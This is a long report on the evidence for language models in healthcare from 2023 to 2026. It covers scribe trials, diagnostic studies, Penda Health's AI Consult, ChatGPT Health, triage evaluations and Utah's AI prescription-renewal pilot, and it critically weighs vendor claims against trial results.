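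Suppliers also change their products often. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial of note-writing software in Wisconsin. The supplier could update the software without telling the researchers, so they had no guarantee that it would work the same way in week 15 as in week 2. They tracked daily figures on use and note-writing, tested them for sudden shifts over rolling two-week periods, and looked for the cause of any shift. This can reveal that a product has changed, but it could easily miss a new kind of error that doesn't make notes take longer to write or sign.

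Few hospitals are equipped to test AI in clinical use. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said in 2024 that he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, 2025). Several hospital groups have since published careful tests of sepsis models, so he may have been too harsh, but he was talking about effects on patients' health, which are much harder to measure than accuracy. Pennic (2026) reports in *CCM and KLAS Research Report* that 93% of health systems use AI and that fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it.

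### What clinicians use the models for

The American Medical Association's 2026 survey asked physicians which AI tools they used in their practice. The survey covered all kinds of AI, but most of the common uses are tasks suited to language models.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
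| Visit notes, charts or billing codes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

"Ambient scribes" do much of the note-writing. This software records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note, which the doctor is supposed to correct and sign. In Wisconsin, 556 clinicians had the software by early 2026 and used it for 64% of the notes it was suitable for.

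Summarizing research is now physicians' most common use of AI, and three times as many use it this way as in 2024. The trials described below tested note-writing and clinical decisions, so they offer little evidence about whether doctors can rely on these summaries.

Many clinicians now use language models through the patient record. ChatGPT for Healthcare gained an integration with Epic's software in 2026, according to *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026). The convenience of access through the record also helped Epic's first sepsis model spread.

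*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a university hospital in Brussels built into Epic. The assistant used Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, which ran on the hospital's computers. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it, and 64% of the physicians used it daily. The hospital then offered it to all staff. Over the next five months, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, mostly to find information, summarise records and draft notes.

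Yuksel concludes that such systems can deliver consistent value, but the figures show only that people used the assistant, not whether its summaries were right, whether it saved time or whether patients benefited. The figures also suggest that enthusiasm was lower after the pilot. Pilot physicians had about 17 conversations each in a month, whereas later users averaged about 15 in five months. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because some later users may have started late and the pilot physicians were probably unusually keen. Staff also sent less feedback as use became routine, so the hospital was less likely to hear about errors from them.

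### Trials of note-writing software

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. For two months from November 2024, 238 physicians in 14 specialties either used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, used its rival Nabla, or worked as usual. The researchers measured time spent on notes from computer logs, so the main result did not depend on the physicians' impressions.

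The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres and compared changes among the 1,809 who received a scribe with changes among the rest. It was not randomised. At four of the centres, the clinicians with scribes had chosen to have one, so they may have been the people who expected to gain most.

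Reported time savings were much larger in simulations and company figures than in either of these studies:

| Evidence | Product | Change in time spent on notes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patient visits | AI scribes | 69% less |
| Microsoft's figures from Northwestern Medicine in Chicago | DAX | 24% less |
| Five academic centres, not randomised | DAX, Abridge or Ambience | about 10% less |
| UCLA randomised trial | Nabla | 9.5% less |
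| UCLA randomised trial | DAX | 1.7% less, which could be chance |

The simulation in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* measured what a scribe can do when clinicians use it for every visit in a controlled setting. In the UCLA trial, physicians used DAX in only a third of visits. At Northwestern they used it in at least half, according to Healthcare IT News' *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds*. Rotenstein's group found that clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient care, compared with 16 minutes for everyone with access.

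Low use probably explains some of the gap between Microsoft's figure and the UCLA result, but not all of it. UCLA's physicians used Nabla even less than DAX and still saved time. The margin of error for DAX runs from 9.4% less time to 5.9% more, which rules out a saving close to 24% at that level of use. A hospital that bought the software because of Microsoft's figure could therefore save less time than it expected.

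One reason to save clinicians time on notes is to reduce burnout. In Wisconsin, 66 clinicians began using an AI scribe called Abridge in three groups, in random order. Work exhaustion was one of the trial's two main outcomes, and the share of clinicians with high exhaustion was 56% without the scribe and 35% with it. Cheng (2026) reports that the other main outcome, professional fulfilment, did not improve significantly. After the team removed a few extreme values, the estimated saving was about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day. UW Health's headline, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, does not distinguish between the two main outcomes.

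Clinicians in these trials knew whether they had the software, so hope or disappointment could have influenced their answers about exhaustion. The problem is worse in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which had no comparison group to show how much burnout would have changed without the scribes. It reported that burnout among clinicians at six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days. The scribes also did not clearly shorten the working day. Rotenstein's group found no significant change in after-hours work, and the reduction in Wisconsin was no longer significant once the team excluded outliers.

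*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pools 13 studies of AI scribes and rates the evidence that they save time as low-certainty. According to the review, most of the research concerns two products, Abridge and DAX.

Hospitals can still have good reasons to buy an AI scribe. In Wisconsin the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. Across the five centres, clinicians with AI scribes saw about one more patient every two weeks and brought in an estimated $167 more a month.

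The trials did not measure patients' health, though mistakes in notes could affect it. UCLA's physicians said that clinically significant inaccuracies appeared "occasionally", and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event. Doctors have to catch these mistakes before they sign the notes. By early 2026 the Wisconsin scribe had drafted 208,447 notes. If one in a thousand still contained a serious mistake after the doctor's review, there would be about 200 such notes in patients' records, and other doctors could act on them.

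### Doctors diagnosing with and without a model

In the best-known trial, by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and the others had only those sources. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps. The table compares this trial with two later ones.

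| Participants | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 physicians, general cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 70 clinicians, with a structured way of working with the model | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| 68 medical students, cases of joint and immune disease | 32.4% | 77.5% | below 77.5% |

The two-percentage-point difference in Goh's trial could easily be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the result excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians who had access to it. Those physicians may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first idea or rejected correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. Physicians with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. That difference was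 not significant either.

*From Tool to Teammate* describes an attempt to solve this problem by changing how doctors used the model. The clinician and the model assessed the case independently, and the model then wrote a comparison that pointed out where they disagreed. Clinicians did better with this arrangement than with ordinary sources, whether they saw the model's opinion before or after giving their own. This suggests that how a hospital presents the advice matters a good deal, though the trials also used different cases and model versions.

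Users who know less seem to gain more. The students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* more than doubled their score. Doctors who did not specialize in breast cancer had also gained most from Watson for Oncology, but the student trial could compare answers with correct diagnoses.

Models may also help with treatment decisions. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial of 92 physicians in which those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on five cases about managing patients. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which would be hard to fit into a 15-minute appointment.

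All these trials used written cases, in which someone had already gathered the relevant facts. MYCIN's 1979 evaluation had the same limitation. A doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask and examine first, and a model can't use a finding that no one has recorded.

### The Penda Health trial in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and often work without a doctor to consult. In 2019 and 2020 Penda added simple decision trees to its record software. The trees and other quality improvement work raised adherence to treatment guidelines from 40% to more than 90% within a year, but the trees covered only some common conditions.

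In 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which sent the record to a language model when the clinical officer clicked a button. Officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. Penda therefore redesigned it to run whenever an officer finished a section of the record. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer can choose to read. A red warning pops up for a serious problem, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

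The team had to work hard to prevent alert fatigue. Early versions gave too many red warnings about missing details in the patient's history, so the team relaxed the standard. Advice that arrived when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy was also a problem, because the officer had often already explained the treatment and found it awkward to change.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without AI Consult. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which supplied the model. Independent physicians reviewed the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the software. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

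Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a trial of patient outcomes at 16 Penda clinics. Three of them worked for Penda and none for OpenAI. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because symptoms had not cleared up.

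| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

Treatment failed slightly more often with the software, but after statistical adjustment the odds of failure were 23% lower (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction changed because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for instance, contributed 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics were sicker, the raw percentages would be misleading. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily take this to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had failures, but the decrease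 appears only after adjustment.

The researchers estimate that the software prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from preventing 13 to causing one. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Failures were rarer than they expected, so the trial could not detect a small effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference.

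The trial did find better notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to consider the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult. However, they could judge only what the officer had written, and the software comments on gaps in the record, so it can improve a note without changing the patient's care. The researchers found no clear improvement in particular decisions, such as prescribing antibiotics for fever, although some of the groups compared were small.

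AI Consult was also cheap, at about 4 cents per patient. Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Neither figure includes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

The Penda researchers asked experts to review 1,000 of the red warnings. The experts rated 918 of them fully or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 716 cases. Since so few warnings contained bad advice, most of these must have been cases in which officers did not fully follow good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

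Clinicians may still be prone to automation bias with language models. Radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment, and a language model can explain a wrong answer fluently. Trials that report only average scores may hide the problem. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor in 75. The doctor could score 90 by copying the model every time, but would then accept all ten of its errors, including some that the doctor would have avoided alone. Researchers have to analyse the cases the model got wrong to see how often this happens.

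Many doctors also worry about losing skills they no longer practise. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88% were at least mildly concerned about this. Seventy percent were somewhat or very concerned about students and doctors in training, but only 28% about themselves. HealthLeaders reports that the possible harm to clinicians' thinking was the main worry at a forum for chief medical officers, though it did not expect this to slow adoption. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) describes hospitals adding safeguards to preserve physicians' independent judgement.

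Evidence on loss of skill is still limited. Agweyu's group cites an observational study that raised this concern about doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI, but that software analyses images, and using it is quite different from asking a language model for advice. Skills may instead have improved at Penda, where the share of visits in which an officer's initial entries triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the first study. However, officers may only have learned to fill in the record in a way that avoided warnings.

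A convincing test would measure how well clinicians perform without the software after using it for a year or more, and compare them with colleagues who never had it. Neither Penda study did this. Such a test matters most for trainees, who may never learn a skill if the software does the task for them.

### What hospitals refuse to deploy and what they have dropped

In October 2026, technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other organisations described AI uses they still would not deploy (Bruce, 2026, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*). Hospitals are most clearly reluctant to use software that acts without a person checking it. In a survey reported by Becker's Hospital Review in *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, 62.5% of health system leaders named misinterpreted data as the top risk of AI without human oversight, and 75% said they relied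 on people to validate its output. All the published percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so the survey may have had as few as eight respondents.

Keeping a person in charge is sensible but a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a doctor who signs dozens of model-drafted notes a week may stop reading them closely, particularly if most are correct.

Some hospitals have already dropped AI products. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) lists examples, not all of them language models, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and cameras meant to prevent falls at Renown. Bruce reports that the tools were dropped because patients ignored them or Epic had made them redundant, so these withdrawals are stronger evidence of poor purchasing than of danger to patients.

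### Whether the pattern of overreach recurs

Companies still claim more than the evidence supports. Microsoft's figure for DAX is the clearest example, although it came from a real hospital group and was less extravagant than IBM's claims for Watson. OpenAI presented the first Penda study as a reduction in errors, which was accurate but gave little information about patients' health. The paper reported no significant difference in patients' recovery.

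Use in untested settings is probably a greater risk with language models than with earlier systems. A sepsis model could only predict sepsis, but a doctor can ask the same chatbot about sepsis and cancer drugs. Mateen told NPR that he was working to introduce AI Consult around the world. The trial took place in a single private network of urban clinics with regular audits and good electronic records, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to rural or public clinics. They also think clinics with lower standards might benefit more, which is plausible, but those clinics may lack the records, internet connections or staff that the system needs.

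The first Penda study showed fewer errors but did not prove that patients benefited, so researchers ran a trial of patient outcomes and published its inconclusive result. IBM never published an outcome trial of Watson for Oncology.

Adoption has again moved faster than independent checking, but the gap is shorter for note-writing than it was for computer-aided mammography. The first of Rotenstein's five centres introduced scribes in June 2023, and the UCLA trial began 17 months later. American clinics had used computer-aided mammography for nine years before Fenton's group published the first large study of its everyday use. More physicians now use language models to summarise charts and research than to get diagnostic advice. The evidence on these summaries lags further behind adoption than the evidence on note-writing does.

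Language models also avoid two problems that kept early systems out of hospitals. MYCIN's users had to retype the patient's data, whereas a scribe removes typing and AI Consult reads what the officer has already entered. The models are more capable, too. INTERNIST-1 made fewer correct diagnoses than the hospital's doctors in 1982, while GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians in Goh's trial. Clinicians will probably keep using products that save them effort and are usually right, whether or not anyone proves that patients benefit.

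Frequent model updates make that proof harder to obtain. The Penda trial used GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released better models before the results appeared. Enrolling the 139,000 patients that Mateen thinks necessary would take the same clinics more than three years at the trial's recruitment rate, and the tested model would be long out of date by then.

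## Language models used by patients, 2023–2026

From MYCIN to AI Consult, clinical AI reached patients through a clinician, usually at a hospital or clinic that had chosen the product. Now anyone with a phone can describe a symptom to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT and get advice within seconds, often with no one else able to notice if the advice is wrong.

A 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research group, found that 32% of American adults had asked an AI chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*). In a June report, KFF (2026) put monthly use of AI tools for health at 29%, up from about 17% two years earlier. OpenAI says the number of people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week rose from 230 million in January to more than 300 million in July (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available,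 moving deeper into consumer health*).

Most people in the March poll wanted quick advice, but one in five of those who used AI for health gave cost or poor access to care as a major reason. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports from the same poll that 40% of uninsured people had used AI for health, compared with 31% of the insured. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test of chatbots' advice on urgency, reports that 41% of users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, so a chatbot can affect whether a patient sees a doctor.

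### Health products and their disclaimers

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space for health questions, where users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. Access began with a waitlist. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health With Apple Health Integration* (2026) reported that people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not join.

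The early testers had more than 70% of their ChatGPT health conversations outside the separate space. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the version that the company began offering to all adult users in the United States on 23 July. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now draw on connected records in any conversation, for example to compare a blood test with earlier ones.

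In January, OpenAI said that ChatGPT Health was not intended for diagnosis or treatment (HLTH, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health With b.well to Connect Medical Records*, 2026). In July it added that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that people should discuss medical decisions with their provider.

OpenAI makes much bolder claims about quality. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the company asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A second panel of physicians rated the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, above the first group's answers. The panel also found that the model missed warning signs or failed to ask for more information less often than the first group did. This is good evidence that the model writes good answers, although OpenAI ran the comparison itself. It doesn't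 show what patients understood or did after reading them.

OpenAI also reported that the share of health answers with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, but it did not give the share before or after. A fall from 10% to 2.9% and a fall from 0.1% to 0.03% are both about 71%, so users cannot tell from the reduction how common these problems still are. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, so even one faulty answer in a thousand would mean a million or more a week.

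### From exam questions to HealthBench

Developers first measured language models' medical ability with multiple-choice questions like those in licensing exams. These questions supply all the relevant facts, but a patient who types "I feel dizzy" leaves some out.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, instead has the model write the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations with a patient or a health professional. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, notes that a language model generated most of the conversations. Doctors then listed what a good reply to each one should contain, and another language model uses these lists to grade the replies. According to The Decoder, 262 doctors from 60 countries took part, and the lists contain about 48,000 points in total.

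Long replies have more chances to satisfy the list, so OpenAI now adjusts scores for length. On the version called HealthBench Professional, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5 scored 57.2 with replies averaging 3,818 characters, and the adjustment reduced this to 51.8. These are the adjusted scores, out of 100, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September:

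| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (34 critical behaviours, such as referring emergencies) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (tasks for clinicians) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

A sound reply can omit many of the listed points, so a score of 58 does not mean that 42% of the replies were wrong. OpenAI thinks the best models are close to a "noise ceiling" on HealthBench, beyond which small differences in score are weak evidence of differences in ability. It recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking further progress, but that test covers clinicians' work, so it is a less direct measure of how well a chatbot handles a worried patient. OpenAI nevertheless cited HealthBench Professional in July when it launched the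 product for consumers.

All these scores also leave out the patient's side of the conversation. The patient's messages are fixed in advance, so nobody has to decide what to mention or whether to believe the reply.

### The Oxford study

Andrew Bean and his colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well people assess medical problems with help from a language model. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom medical scenarios written by doctors, covering ten conditions. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose the next step, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine.

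The models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenarios directly. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) recounts that people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People in the comparison group identified it in more than 40%, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three ways communication between users and chatbots broke down. People often did not know what information the model needed. The models gave very different answers to slightly different questions, and they mixed good and bad advice that users could not tell apart. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis.

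Two participants, for example, described to GPT-4o the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o correctly advised getting help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room. Doctors know that a sudden start is the important clue and would ask about it.

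Communication explains only part of the problem. Even with the full scenario, the models recommended the right next step in about 56% of cases, and people using them chose it in about 44%. Much of the error in this decision, which matters most to someone at home with a symptom, came from the models' own judgement.

The study's participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache knows how it began and doesn't have to find that detail in a written scenario, so the study may have exaggerated the communication problem. It also tested models from late 2024, which OpenAI and other companies have since replaced with much more capable ones. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with late-2026 models. In a registered trial with a similar design, listed by Syfrah, laypeople make a first guess without help, then receive either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine.

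### Models that interview the patient

If patients don't know what to mention, the model could ask them questions. Doctors have long relied on the answers. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases.

In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information, using either the standard questions medical students learn or questions the model chose.

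The model was counted as accurate when its five suggestions included the diagnosis a participant later reported from a health care provider. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. Accuracy did not differ significantly between following the standard questions (77.5%) and letting the model choose its own (72.1%).

Doctors also read 517 of the conversations and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. Other doctors, who did not know who had written which list, found the model's lists more accurate. But the doctors who wrote lists could not question or examine the patients, so the result does not show that the model would outperform a doctor in a consultation.

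Only 1,228 participants, about one in eleven, reported a diagnosis from a provider. Some may have already known the diagnosis when they opened the app, which could have influenced how they described their symptoms. This would be a mild form of the leakage that made Epic's first sepsis model look better than it was.

Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the model's list of possible diagnoses, whereas Bean's group measured what people concluded after the conversation. An interview can fix the first problem found at Oxford, missing information, but it may do little for a user who receives five possible diagnoses and picks the wrong one.

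### How well chatbots judge urgency

Triage, the decision about how soon a patient needs care, can go wrong by advising someone to wait too long (under-triage) or by sending them to hospital unnecessarily (over-triage). *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each. The best model chose correctly between emergency care, ordinary care and self-care 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. The models, which included o1-mini and o4-mini, are now old.

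The first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February 2026, less than seven weeks after the product launched. Ashwin Ramaswamy and his colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 60 cases and varied the circumstances of each in 16 ways, producing 960 responses. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the product under-triaged more than half of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in one asthma case it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting.

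The product's advice also changed when friends or relatives in the scenario played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this multiplied the odds of a different recommendation, usually a less urgent one, by 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The interval is wide, but the finding is worrying because families often do play down symptoms. The patient's race, gender and access to care had no significant effect, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026).

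OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect normal use, in which people answer follow-up questions and add context (Advisory Board, 2026). The researchers had prohibited the product from asking follow-up questions and required it to answer with one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) checked how much this mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They first found that the headline figure of 52% came from only four of the 60 cases, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each case had 16 variations, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 responses. The figure therefore covers only two illnesses, and the rate for emergencies in general could be very different.

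They then gave the original 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in different formats.

| Format | Correct urgency, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answer in free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

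OpenAI's objection implies that results should be better with free text, but here they were worse, partly because of the scoring. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had told the patient to get care the same day, but the graders had to score that as C, which meant within 24 to 48 hours. Many free-text answers also told the patient to check something first and go to hospital depending on the result. The test allowed only one message, so it couldn't show what would have happened next.

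In a smaller experiment using the team's own asthma case, the answer format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 multiple-choice answers.

The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But the new results are not reassuring either, because "today" may be too late for a patient whose breathing is failing. Advice that depends on a further check also works only if the patient can carry out that check. *CARE-Bench* describes a related fault in a ChatGPT reply from May 2026, which mixed self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, leaving the user without a clear next step.

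Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their work does not address another of Ramaswamy's findings. The product was supposed to display a suicide crisis line when a user was at high risk, but the line appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described a specific plan to harm themselves. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI was measuring the model's replies, not whether the crisis line appears.

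### Evidence of harm and benefit

ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, named the misuse of AI chatbots as the biggest health technology hazard of 2026. Its report cites chatbots that gave confident but wrong diagnoses, invented body parts and recommended unnecessary tests. Documenting these errors is much easier than finding out how many people acted on them and were hurt. Nobody keeps a record of people who stayed at home on a chatbot's advice, whereas a hospital can count the patients whom a sepsis model missed.

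Published reviews have the same gap. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which evaluators judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers to vague symptom questions to be correct. It notes that the researchers did not measure actual misdiagnosis or delayed treatment. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mainly on what people said they thought or did. In some experiments, people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's, which would limit both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice.

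Evidence of benefit is just as thin. According to Advisory Board, Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher in Boston, has said that chatbots can help patients understand their conditions. An early user quoted by OpenAI said that ChatGPT had organised a scattered medical history into a clear timeline and written summaries to share with a physical therapist. Explaining a scan report is probably safer than judging whether symptoms are an emergency, because the patient has already seen a doctor. People without insurance or a nearby clinic may have more to gain, but none of the studies described here followed them to see whether they got suitable care sooner or recovered faster.

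### Automated prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions, in a pilot with the company Doctronic. The system can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists safeguards including physician review for the first 250 patients.

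Renewals are a sensible place to start because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine. But a renewal is also a chance to notice a side effect or a new illness. In May the state's AI office considered whether the system should need access to the patient's health record (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026)). Without the record, the system may miss a problem that the patient doesn't mention.

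In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians therefore disagreed with six or seven recommended renewals for every 100 requests. Some of the disagreements may have been trivial, but in a fully automatic system no physician would have reviewed those renewals.

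This result again measures concordance, and it has most of the weaknesses that concordance had for Watson for Oncology. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The physicians also saw the system's recommendation before agreeing with it, so automation bias could have raised the figure. Utah's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the AI office about the pilot in April, after others had raised safety concerns (ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*). When the results came out in May, doctors were still checking every renewal, so the data do not yet cover the system working alone.

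### Which rules apply to a general chatbot

The FDA's exemption for decision support covers only software that advises health professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients can't qualify. But it may not need the exemption, because device law applies only to products that their makers intend for medical purposes. OpenAI's statement that its product is not for diagnosis or treatment therefore matters legally as well as medically. It is unclear how far such a disclaimer protects a company that also advertises its model's ability to recognise when a user may need urgent care. European device law also depends on the maker's stated purpose.

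State laws on medical practice may also apply to these systems. Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its contract, which suggests that officials thought those laws might otherwise apply. It is less clear whether such laws cover a chatbot that only gives advice, since books and websites do that too.

Privacy protection is weaker than many patients probably assume. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, does not cover consumer health apps (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*), so users depend mainly on the company's promises. OpenAI says it does not use connected medical records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target advertisements. If a user types the same facts into an ordinary chat without connecting any records, the standard training settings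 apply.

### Overreach and the comparison with a web search

OpenAI's health claims are more careful than IBM's were for Watson. OpenAI has reported how physicians rated written answers, but it has not promised that users will be healthier. News coverage and hospitals' publicity, both favorable and critical, have sometimes been less careful. Mount Sinai, for example, wrote in an announcement that ChatGPT Health had 40 million daily users, although the product still had a waitlist at the time. That figure is probably for ChatGPT as a whole.

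A chatbot that accepts any question from anybody will almost inevitably be used in settings where it has not been tested. A disclaimer does little to prevent this, because people consult chatbots when they are wondering whether they need a doctor, and the evidence on how well chatbots judge urgency is among the weakest there is. The Oxford study also shows that a model's accuracy is not proof of benefit. The models named the condition in 19 cases out of 20 on their own, but people who used them were worse at naming it than people who used a search engine.

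Independent checks of ChatGPT Health came unusually quickly. The public began asking the general chatbot medical questions in late 2022, but Bean's group did not release its results until 2025.

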